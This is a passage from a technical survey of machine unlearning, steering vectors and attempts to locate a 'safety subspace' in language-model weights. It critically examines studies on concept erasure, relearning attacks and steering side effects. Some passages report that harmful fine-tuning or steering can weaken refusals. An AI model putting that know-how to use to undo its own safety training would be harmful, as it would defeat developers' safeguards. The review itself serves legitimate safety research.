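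OracleGrad scored 0.915, mostly because of its privileged information. A second test was more informative. The researchers trained the models a little further on other people's details and counted how many forgotten email addresses returned. The fewest returned with OracleGrad, somewhat more with SimNPO, and many with AlphaEdit and MemFlex. This fits the second explanation for the earlier studies. SimNPO could change a model's answers without targeting the weights that stored them, so testing only the answers would make location look unimportant.

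The evidence linking location to durability is still weak. SimNPO resisted recovery just as well as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licences. The two methods also have different training objectives, which may explain part of the gap on email addresses. Applying OracleGrad's objective to an equal number of randomly chosen weights would show how much the location contributes.

Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that dense models may not always store memories in a well-defined place. Their training procedure put the facts in such a place, and the forget and retain groups had disjoint weights by design. The owner of an ordinary model can't assume either condition.

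### Concept knowledge in the token embeddings

A search can also miss part of a fact because it never looks in the right kind of component. Most methods for erasing a subject from a language model edit its feed-forward layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, instead edited the token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, has three steps:

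1. Rewrite the embeddings as sums of shared directions, each of which contributes to only 1% of the tokens under study.
2. Select the directions that contribute mainly to tokens from texts about the target subject, and use a language model to check the selection.
3. Subtract those directions' contributions from the subject's tokens, and leave the rest of each embedding unchanged.

The last step is e ← e − δΣYᵢzᵢ, where e is a token's embedding, zᵢ is a selected direction and Yᵢ is its contribution. At δ = 1 the edit subtracts exactly the estimated contribution, though larger values often worked better. Because the edit removes only part of an embedding, a token can keep its other meanings. After the researchers used EMBER and a second method to remove Harry Potter from Gemma, the model failed to recognise Harry Potter but still answered correctly about Prince Harry.

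They tested 18 subjects with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change to the model | Target subject | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Random noise in the same embeddings | 76.9% | 90.6% |
| EMBER | 45.8% | 85.4% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% |

Adding EMBER to RMU hardly changed the score on the target subject, but it reduced the damage to similar subjects. It also made the unlearning more durable. After further training on a few passages about the target, accuracy rose to 70% with RMU alone and 47% with both methods. On Gemma, the figures were 56% and 47%. On open-ended questions, though, adding EMBER slightly raised Llama's accuracy on the target, from 4.2% to 8.1%.

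Random changes to the same embeddings did much less, which shows that the direction of the edit matters but not that the embeddings store the facts. A model that can no longer process the word "Hogwarts" properly may fail to look up facts about Hogwarts that remain in later layers. The edit could be removing a cue as well as, or instead of, the knowledge. Suslik and colleagues also point out that they edited English tokens, so the same subject could still be accessible in another language.

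### A measure of overlap

An owner who finds all the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge still has to know what else depends on them. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which generates pictures from text prompts. They gave it 50 prompts for each concept and recorded a vector of average activations for each prompt, taken at one layer halfway through generation. The vectors for all the prompts that produce a horse make up the horse region.

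Their entanglement coefficient, κ, is the share of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover, after enlarging every region by a fixed margin. Nobody can measure the regions' volumes directly, so the researchers estimated κ from the samples. They took the typical distance between two of the target's vectors, then calculated what share of the target's vectors had a neighbouring concept's vector within that distance. The estimate was 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

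They then proved a lower bound on the disturbance to other concepts. Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let γ be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for other concepts' prompts, and let L be the fastest rate at which the chance of drawing a concept can change as activations move. Then

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

In the proof, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse before the edit and does so with probability at most ε afterwards, so the probability falls by at least 1 − ε. The probability can change by at most L per unit of movement in the activations, so the activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The activations must also move for other concepts' prompts in the shared part of the region, and the proof assumes that at least a fraction κ of those concepts' prompts fall there.

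The researchers estimated L at about 0.174. If an owner accepts a 5% chance of a horse, the activations for horse prompts must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. Multiplying by 0.81 gives a minimum average movement of 4.4 for other concepts. The minimum for castles is 1.5.

### Thirteen attempts to remove a concept

Wang and colleagues compared 13 unlearning methods on the five concepts. They tested each edited model with prompts that named the target, indirect prompts that only suggested it (such as a jockey at a racetrack), and prompts for neighbouring concepts such as donkeys. They used an image classifier to score the pictures. The table gives averages for six of the methods, with accuracy on neighbouring concepts shown as a share of the original model's accuracy.

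| Method | Target absent when named | Target appears when suggested | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |

None of the 13 methods averaged both above 90% on the first measure and above 80% on the last. But thorough removal requires less damage than the extreme results suggest. The target returned less often with SLD than with STEREO, and SLD preserved three times as much of the neighbours, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

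The damage rose with overlap for STEREO, which preserved 32% of the neighbours of castles but only 2% of the neighbours of dogs. Across the ten concepts with individual results, including five the researchers added later, methods passed both thresholds only on castles and snakes, which had the lowest κ. The trend was weaker in other results. Among the five added concepts, average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. ESD, another method, preserved 94% of the neighbours of dogs, the most entangled of the main targets, but it removed dogs from only 75% of the pictures that should have shown them.

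The choice of neighbours affects what these figures mean. The neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, all dogs themselves. An owner who wants a model to stop drawing dogs would presumably not want it to keep drawing labradors, yet the test counts their disappearance as collateral damage. It can also count a labrador drawn in response to "dog" as a success, because the classifier treats the two as different labels. The doubt here is about whether the knowledge to remove has been correctly distinguished from the knowledge to keep, which has to be settled before asking whether the two can be separated in the model.

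For horses, much of the overlap likewise came from other words for horses. Mares alone covered 78% of the horse region, while donkeys covered 41%, zebras 30% and mules 22%. If only donkeys were worth protecting, the same calculation would give a minimum movement of about 2.2 instead of 4.4. But subtypes do not always overlap heavily. All the neighbours of "snake" were kinds of snake, and its κ was only 0.37.

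### What the bound depends on

The bound limits how far activations move, not how much the pictures degrade. Smoothness caps how much an output can change when activations move a given distance, but the output need not change at all. A donkey's activations could move a long way in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The theorem is therefore compatible with an edit that removes horses and leaves every picture of a donkey intact.

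The step from the target's region to other concepts' prompts is also weak. κ is a share of the horse region, whereas γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. Suppose there are 100 other concepts and five of them cover 81% of the horse region. If the average weights each concept equally, at most 5% of the prompts can fall in the shared part, so the argument guarantees an average movement of only 0.27 rather than 4.4. The proof rules this out by assuming the share of prompts is at least as large as the share of volume.

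Measurements from the same study make the volume assumption hard to accept. When STEREO removed horses, the activations for castles and cars moved by 2.1 on average, and those for ponies, donkeys and deer by about 9.0. With STEREO's 7.5% leakage on horses as ε, the bound requires an average movement of 4.3 across all other concepts. About a third of them would have to move as far as ponies, donkeys and deer did to reach that average. Either the volume assumption fails, or the true values of L or ε are higher than the estimates.

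Enlarging the regions creates another gap in the proof. The enlarged regions can overlap even if no horse prompt ever produces the same vector as a donkey prompt. The proof appeals to continuity to extend the required movement to the enlarged region, but a continuous edit can move one point a lot and a nearby point only a little.

Wang and colleagues tested smoothness by giving different prompts to the unedited model, and found no violations. But the proof requires smoothness when the prompt stays the same and the model changes. An edit to a later layer can change the picture without changing the probed layer's activations, much as suppressing a readout silenced a feature in the small autoencoders without removing it.

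The evidence on minimum displacement is mixed. Six methods that change weights moved the activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 on average, consistent with the required 5.5. But SEOT had no measurable effect at a later layer, so the researchers left it out of a second set of displacement measurements there. It still kept the target out of 83% of the pictures that should have shown it. Unless the measurement missed something, a method can remove a concept from most such pictures without moving the activations at a given layer.

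The measured overlap varies with the layer, the stage of generation and the model. The estimate for castles was 0.27 at the main layer and zero at a later one, and for cats it ranged from 0.36 to 0.78. The castle estimate rose to 0.77 at an earlier stage of generation, and it was 0.72 in a newer model, SDXL. The text encoder of a third model, FLUX, showed no measurable overlap for any of the five targets. An edit might do less damage at a layer where the concepts do not overlap, and a bound from a layer where they overlap does not rule that out.

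The formula's apparent numerical support from STEREO depends on combining measurements from two different layers. The researchers divided κ(1 − ε) by the measured movement of neighbours and got almost the same L for all five concepts, with a spread of 7.8%, but they had measured κ at one layer and movement at another. With the κ values they reported for the layer where they measured movement, L is no longer constant across concepts, ranging from about 0.0015 to 0.0050.

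This doesn't remove the trade-off that the 13 methods showed in practice, but it means κ is better evidence about which concepts to test carefully than about how much damage is unavoidable. A model's owner can estimate κ at several layers before changing the model.

### Protecting the closest knowledge

Average performance on everything retained can hide serious damage to the few things most like the target. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li et al., 2026) therefore splits the retain set into an adjacent part, closely related to the forget set, and a remote part. In one test, a network sorted photographs into 20 broad classes, and the forget set was the photographs of aquarium fish. Photographs of the other four kinds of fish made up the adjacent part, and those of the 95 kinds of things that weren't fish made up the remote part.

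The method first raises the model's error on aquarium fish while holding its error on remote images at the original level. This usually makes the model worse on the other fish, so a second stage retrains it on them. At each step of this retraining, the method removes the part of the update that would change the error on aquarium fish or remote images.

Keeping the average error on aquarium fish constant was not enough, because the network could begin to recognise some of them again while its errors on others grew, leaving the average unchanged. The researchers added a penalty that sorts the errors from smallest to largest and compares them with the sorted errors from the end of the first stage. Without this penalty, accuracy on aquarium fish in new photographs rose to 14.3%. The table gives accuracy on new photographs for the full method and two others.

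| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Two-stage method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

Averaged over all 99 retained kinds, DELETE scores about 79% and the two-stage method 81%, but on the other fish the two methods differ by 75 points.

The result shows that an owner can separate two closely related groups in a model's answers, but it does not show that the network has lost what it learned about aquarium fish. A network trained without them would probably still classify many of them as fish, because it had learned from the other four kinds. This network was right about aquarium fish 2.3% of the time, while random guessing among 20 classes would be right 5% of the time. It must still distinguish aquarium fish from other fish to be wrong so reliably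 about them and right about the others. Cheng and colleagues say they aim for low accuracy rather than a match with a retrained model. That aim poorly suits requests to delete someone's data, where the goal is usually a model that never learned from it.

Low accuracy on the forget set is a better goal when that set contains errors. In another test, a text classifier had learned to label toxic statements about LGBTQ people as normal. The method cut the classifier's agreement with those wrong labels from 78.1% to 14.3% on new text. Accuracy on harmless statements about the same people fell from 95.5% to 85.9%, while accuracy on other text barely changed, so the method still mainly reduced accuracy on text closely related to what it removed.

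Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, apply a similar projection to language models. At each training step, they compute the gradients of the error on some retained examples and remove any part of the forgetting update that lies in the subspace those gradients span. Suppose a model has two weights, and only the first affects the retained examples. A forgetting update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which still helps with forgetting. An update of (5, 0) becomes (0, 0) because all of it would affect the retained examples, so the model forgets nothing at that step.

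The projection provably leaves the error on the retained examples unchanged to first order, so halving the step size cuts the remaining harm to about a quarter. The guarantee is local, so small changes can add up over many steps, and it does not cover facts that the retained examples fail to represent. Adding the projection to SimNPO improved one measure by up to 62% for forgetting and up to 31% for retention. On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy fell by only 0.36%, with no loss of general knowledge.

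In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that removing a concept from an image generator causes collateral damage because methods usually add a correction to the weights. They instead rotate all the weight vectors in a layer together, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them. In a small demonstration, halving the weights hardly affected pictures of a cat, whereas a slight shared rotation changed what the pictures showed. Rotating each vector separately ruined the quality of the pictures. The researchers report that their method removes concepts and preserves the rest better than earlier methods. It was not among the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues compared, so it is unclear how well it would handle indirect prompts and closely related concepts.

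### Which facts survive

Overlap can also affect whether the target knowledge disappears. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with questions about Harry Potter and US senators, using four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They linked characters or senators who appeared together in the source texts. They then scored each question by adding up the entities it mentioned, giving less weight to those further from the central figures. A central character counted as 1, and a character two links away counted as 0.85², or about 0.72.

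Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, WHP, trains a model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. After WHP, the correlations were still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. Another method, GA+KL, directly raises the error on the facts while keeping other answers close to the original. After GA+KL, the correlations were negative in every case, from −0.14 to −0.25, so models had become less likely to retain well-connected facts than others.

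Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so GA+KL damages those weights repeatedly. They suggest that WHP changes the model's answers but leaves its way of retrieving the facts largely intact.

To test for a causal effect, they rewrote low-scoring questions to name more entities, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after WHP but fell from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Rewriting high-scoring questions to lower their scores had the opposite effects. This shows that wording affects how often an unlearned model answers correctly, and that the direction of the effect depends on the unlearning method. The result is weaker evidence about how the facts are stored, because a question that names the bill also gives the model a better clue. Separating the effect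 of the clue from the effect of storage would require models that differ in how they learned the facts, as in a controlled test described later.

The negative correlations are also small. Even at −0.25, the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether a model recalls a fact. Still, the reversal matters when checking the result of unlearning. After a method like WHP, questions about the most prominent people and events are most likely to reveal remaining knowledge, but an auditor who asked only those questions after GA+KL would tend to miss obscure facts that survived.

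## Steering vectors and the search for a safety subspace

Unlike most unlearning methods, steering does not change a model's weights, so an owner can adjust the strength of the steering, restrict it to some prompts or switch it off. It still depends on finding a direction that changes one behaviour without affecting the others.

To build a vector for formal writing, a researcher collects n pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that calls for formal text and one that calls for casual text. The model processes them all, and the researcher records the activations h at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference,

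v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)],

where xᵢ⁺ is the formal prompt in pair i and xᵢ⁻ is the casual one. When the model later writes text, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

If activations average (4, 1, 2) on the formal prompts and (1, 1, 3) on the casual ones, their difference v is (3, 0, −1). Adding v at a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (2, 5, 2) to (3.5, 5, 1.5). A negative strength makes the text more casual, and a very large strength in either direction makes it incoherent.

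Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies steering in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

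### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A direction detects a concept if texts that show the concept score higher along it than texts that don't. It controls the concept if adding it to the activations makes the model express the concept more. Detection depends on how activations vary across texts, while control depends on how later layers use the activations they receive.

Suppose one part of a model outputs a number a, another part outputs a number b, and the later layers express truthfulness with strength 2a − b. In truthful texts a is 3 and b is 2, so the strength is 4. In untruthful texts a is 1 and b is 0, so the strength is 2. The two kinds of text can be told apart perfectly from b alone, and b is higher in the truthful ones, but adding 1 to b lowers the strength by 1 in every text.

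Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found this reversal in real models. They steered single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for short-term rewards) and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each model and concept, they took heads whose vectors detected the concept well and steered each one at more than 40 strengths. They then picked the three vectors that most strongly suppressed the concept when added and, for comparison, three that promoted it. They tested the resulting 90 vectors on new questions.

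One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen detected the concept with an AUROC of 0.97, but the more of it the researchers added, the less often the model chose wealth-seeking answers. Earlier studies had found that steering can backfire on a minority of inputs, whereas the 45 inverted vectors in this study backfired on average. The reversal occurred in all 15 combinations of model and concept, but the researchers selected the strongest cases, so the results don't show how common it is.

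Torop and colleagues also found a way to predict the reversal without generating text. They steered one head and measured how later heads that also detect the concept responded. The later heads' scores for the concept tended to rise with ordinary vectors and to fall with inverted ones, as if the concept were absent. The sign of the average response classified 82% of the 90 vectors correctly. They treat this response as a diagnostic and do not claim that it explains the reversal.

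They then applied the test to inference-time intervention, which pushes all the heads that best detect a concept towards that concept. Reversing the push on heads with a negative average response improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all on Qwen. The gains suggest that the original method often pushes some heads the wrong way. An accurate classifier for a concept therefore does not satisfy the location premise for steering, which requires a place where changing the activations changes the behaviour as intended.

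### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that does control a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs cannot single out one correct steering vector. Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a table that gives the rate at which each output changes with each activation. The outputs here are logits, the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. For a small strength α,

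o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

If v₀ is in the kernel of J, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to the steering vector v does not change the outputs to first order.

Suppose a layer has three activations and the model has two outputs. The first output is the sum of the first and third activations, and the second output is the sum of the second and third. Adding (1, 1, −1) to the activations changes neither output, so this vector is in the kernel. Steering with (2, 0, 0) raises the first output by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Subtracting twice the kernel vector from this steering vector gives (0, −2, 2), which has the same effect on the outputs even though the two steering vectors are at right angles.

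The algebra is correct, but the kernel contains nonzero vectors only if the rank of J, the number of independent directions that affect the outputs, is smaller than the layer's width. Language models have tens of thousands of outputs and typically a few thousand activations per layer, so J can have full rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and argue that the effective rank is much lower in practice. They found that activations at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B varied noticeably along only 59 of 4,096 directions.

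That measurement covers the activations a model produces, not how changing those activations affects its outputs. The activations might never vary along some direction on their own, yet pushing them along it could still change the outputs a lot. The measurement also used only 200 prompts. If each supplied one vector, the activations could vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the layer's dimensions would have looked unused in any model.

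The Jacobian also changes from one input to the next, so a vector in the kernel for one prompt may affect the outputs for another. The proof's claim about all prompts therefore requires a direction that lies in every prompt's kernel. Finally, the approximation ignores terms that grow roughly with the square of the steering strength.

The researchers built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, then added random vectors at right angles to them rather than testing kernel vectors directly. Across ten random vectors per trait, the trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which the researchers consider negligible. But in a later test with varied prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

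The measured changes in the logits fit the kernel explanation badly. Steering Qwen for formality moved its logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9, whereas a kernel vector would have barely moved them. The researchers point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further, by 57.8. But that replacement removes the original vector as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are at right angles, the expected distance is √(43.7² + 40.9²), or 59.9, so the comparison is no evidence that the perpendicular vector was special.

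The results therefore support the weaker claim that very different vectors can have similar effects on a chosen trait. Braun found the same with seven types of prompt, which produced vectors in clearly different directions that worked about equally well. Successful steering doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation of formality. This doesn't make steering less effective, and Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limit as "representational, not functional".

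The difference between the strong and weak claims also matters for side effects. Two vectors that differ by a true kernel vector have the same first-order effect on every output, including unwanted ones. When vectors are only known to have the same effect on formality, their other effects may differ, so side effects have to be measured separately for each vector.

### Side effects across safety tests

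Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering for one goal affects a model's other behaviours. They used five steering methods to try to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They then tested the models on 18 datasets, which also covered reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation.

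Side effects on reasoning averaged less than 2%. Social behaviours and moral or political judgement changed most, by more than 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, performance on a social behaviour fell by 76%. Reducing hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning.

On Llama, two steering methods with the same goal both made the model invent unsupported facts less often, but they had opposite side effects. PCA, which adds the main direction of variation, also made it contradict a supplied text less often, while CAA, which adds an average difference, made it do so more often.

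Conditional steering tries to limit side effects by steering only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, it was as effective as steering chosen purely for its strength, with side effects close to those of a more cautious version. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added only minor side effects. It did worse for bias, because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions and the method intervened when it should not have.

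Conditional steering separates the prompts it should act on from those it shouldn't, but it doesn't separate directions. Behaviour is protected on prompts that don't trigger it. On prompts that do, the steering vector can still change more than its target. On Llama, conditional steering against contradictions left the model partly willing to answer harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral judgement.

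### A map of effects on 67 behaviours

A safety benchmark covers only the side effects its designers thought to test. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how steering one behaviour affected all the others on a list of 67, which included thoroughness, initiative and detection of harmful intent. They found vectors that reliably moved 52 of the behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, 52 in Gemma 3 12B and 47 in Qwen2.5 7B. They steered with each vector at five strengths and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 4 on every behaviour.

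Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. Steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. So the side effects came from these particular vectors, not from disturbing the activations in general.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in steering's effects. At one end, answers became longer, more explanatory and more proactive in offering help, and at the other they became terse. Many behaviours that people name separately therefore moved together. The same pattern accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in unsteered answers, so an owner could not have inferred its importance from the model's normal behaviour.

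The effect between two behaviours often depended on which one was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict these opposite effects. The best measure of similarity explained only 23% of the variation, and a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal. Checking that a new vector is nearly perpendicular to a safety direction therefore gives little assurance that it won't affect safety.

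Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from unsteered text alone. They trained a probe rⱼ, a set of weights that detects behaviour j from the activations at a later layer. They also trained a linear map W that predicts the later activations from those at the steered layer. The forecast for the effect of steering vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

rⱼ · (Wvᵢ).

The method's prediction can differ when the two behaviours swap roles, because it represents the steered behaviour with a steering vector and the affected one with a probe. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was much worse at ranking the changes across all behaviours. Its rank correlations with the measured effects were 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 to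 0.91.

Replacing the predicted activations with those measured during steering improved the forecast only slightly. Most of the error therefore came from the probes, which are trained to detect a behaviour in ordinary text and may not detect how steering changes it. An owner can use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

### Side effects of finer features

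A steering vector built from contrasting prompts may combine several differences between the prompts. Sparse autoencoders offer narrower directions, because each feature is meant to represent one concept. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested 300 features in each of four language models. For each feature, Duan measured whether steering had a consistent effect across contexts, and how many features at a later layer the steering moved per unit of change in the output.

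Collateral spread varied between features, and some of the variation was predictable beforehand. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was crowding, meaning how closely a feature's direction resembled those of its neighbours, as one would expect if superposition makes features overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on the output.

Duan then ranked new features by how cleanly they should steer and tested them on new text. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had less spread, moving 0.21 later features per unit of output change compared with 0.28 for those predicted to be messy, but their effects were no more consistent. In Pythia 70M, their effects were more consistent, but their spread was not clearly lower. They did better on both measures only in GPT-2 small. Spread is an imperfect measure of damage, because a feature for "surgeon"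 might properly activate one for "hospital".

Medical reports make it clearer what counts as damage. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, steered MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Steering it to describe a pacemaker in more detail should not change its account of the lungs. The researchers compared reports with and without steering for 7,906 imaging studies, and a language model scored changes related to the target separately from all others.

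The researchers describe the results as mixed, with success depending on the feature. They had selected features with clear interpretations, which were rare, as only 288 of 16,384 features had a description that predicted well when the feature would be active. A clear label helps an owner choose what to steer, but the owner still needs to check the reports for changes elsewhere.

### Looking for safety in the weights

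Side effects show that particular vectors are not selective, but a better-chosen set of directions might still capture safety and nothing else. Such a set would be useful to developers because further training can make a safe model less safe, even when the data is harmless. If safety had its own subspace, developers could protect it during training while updating the rest of the model without restriction.

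Ponkshe and colleagues tested this idea in five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They subtracted the weights of each original model from those of its aligned version, which developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix, they ranked the directions of this change by size and kept the top k. They repeated the analysis with models they had trained only on examples of safe answers.

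They then trained the aligned models further on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. Let Δ be the resulting change in a weight matrix, and let P be the projection onto the top k directions. The parallel projection adds only PΔ, the part of the change inside the proposed safety subspace, to the aligned model. The orthogonal projection adds only (I − P)Δ, the part outside it, where I is the identity matrix. For comparison, they also used k directions chosen at random from the alignment change, and k from a random matrix.

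The measure of usefulness was accuracy on maths problems. Another language model scored the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. If the subspace were specific to safety, the parallel projection should preserve much of the harmful training's effect but no more of the maths training's effect than random directions do.

The size of the changes provided no evidence of such a subspace. The share of Δ inside the subspace grew in proportion to k and was about the same for harmful training, maths training and random directions. The effect on behaviour, however, depended on the directions. The table, calculated from the reported scores, shows how much of the full training's effect remained when the researchers kept half the possible directions, and compares this with directions from the random matrix.

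| Model | Maths gain, top directions | Maths gain, random | Harmfulness gain, top directions | Harmfulness gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

The top directions preserved more of both effects in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect along these directions, and that the directions do not encode safety in particular.

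But the two effects did not always rise by the same amount. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for maths. In Llama 2 7B, it was 27 percentage points for harmfulness and 10 for maths. Rounding makes the maths figures imprecise, since the full training raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by only seven points. The table is strong evidence against a subspace that contains only safety, but it does not rule out directions that matter somewhat more for safety than for maths.

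### Removing harm from a mixed training set

In practice, a developer is more likely to have a mostly useful dataset with some harmful examples. The researchers therefore trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. In Llama 2 7B, this raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. They then used the orthogonal projection to try to remove the harmfulness and keep the maths accuracy.

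Removing more directions reduced both usefulness and harmfulness. Usefulness fell faster when the top directions were removed than when random ones were, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate in both cases. A developer would therefore have done no better by targeting the alignment directions. The pattern is clearer than its size, because the study labels the accompanying table of scores as the parallel projection, and those scores rise with the number of directions.

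The failure might only mean that the researchers had looked in the wrong subspace, so they compared the main directions of different training changes without assuming which ones encoded safety. Their measure of overlap is 0 when two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Alignment training and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so they should overlap most if they act on a shared safety subspace. But this pair did not overlap most in any model, and harmful training overlapped more with maths training than with alignment training.

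Part of that overlap may arise because the maths and harmful training started from the same aligned model and used the same settings. This can't explain the result for the models trained only on safe answers, because the greatest overlap there was between maths training and safety training, which had different starting points.

The researchers also found no clean separation in any single layer they tested in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, or in a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained for safety with a different method. Projection left general knowledge and refusals of harmless requests stable in the two models tested, so the results did not come from a general loss of ability or from models that refused everything.

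### Which subspaces the study did not test

The researchers also compared activations on maths prompts with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts. This rules out a largely separate region for harmful prompts, but the comparison could easily miss a small difference.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts each vary along 100 directions and share 99 of them. The overlap is 0.99, yet an unshared direction might still distinguish the two kinds of prompt perfectly. A steering vector is meant to capture such a difference, but the study ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. Its weight experiments likewise ranked directions by the size of the training change, so a small change that matters greatly for refusal could rank low.

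Ponkshe and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with successful steering. Steering shows that a direction can control refusal in one version of a model, at one layer and for certain prompts. They tested for a stable subspace that encodes safety alone and that a developer can edit without affecting what the model has learned. Their experiments are evidence against the separation premise for large linear subspaces. They did not test curved regions, or subspaces chosen by measuring which directions affect safety most and usefulness least.

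### Protecting abilities instead of safety

A developer may not need to find a safety subspace. Safety training often makes a model less capable, and orthogonal gradient projection, a method from 2026, reduces this loss by protecting the directions that matter for the model's other abilities. The projection method for unlearning described earlier uses the same idea.

Let g be the gradient of the error on safety examples, and let the columns of Q be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the gradients for a set of ability examples. The method replaces g with

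g′ = g − QQᵀg.

Training then moves the weights against g′, which still reduces the error on safety examples unless g lies entirely within the protected subspace.

Suppose the ability gradient points along (0.6, 0.8) and the safety gradient is (2, 1). Their cosine is 0.89, so they are heavily entangled. Removing the component of the safety gradient that lies along the ability gradient leaves (0.8, −0.6). A small step against this vector reduces the safety error a fifth as much as a step against the full safety gradient at the same learning rate, but it does not affect the ability example. The method works here even though safety has no subspace of its own, because it needs only some part of the safety update to lie outside the protected directions.

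This success is consistent with the negative result. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered a finished training change through the directions in which alignment had changed the model most, whereas gradient projection chooses directions by their effect on examples of what the developer wants to keep. Like the unlearning version, gradient projection protects only what its examples represent, and later training by someone else may still weaken the safety behaviour.

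## Models trained to keep the two kinds of information apart

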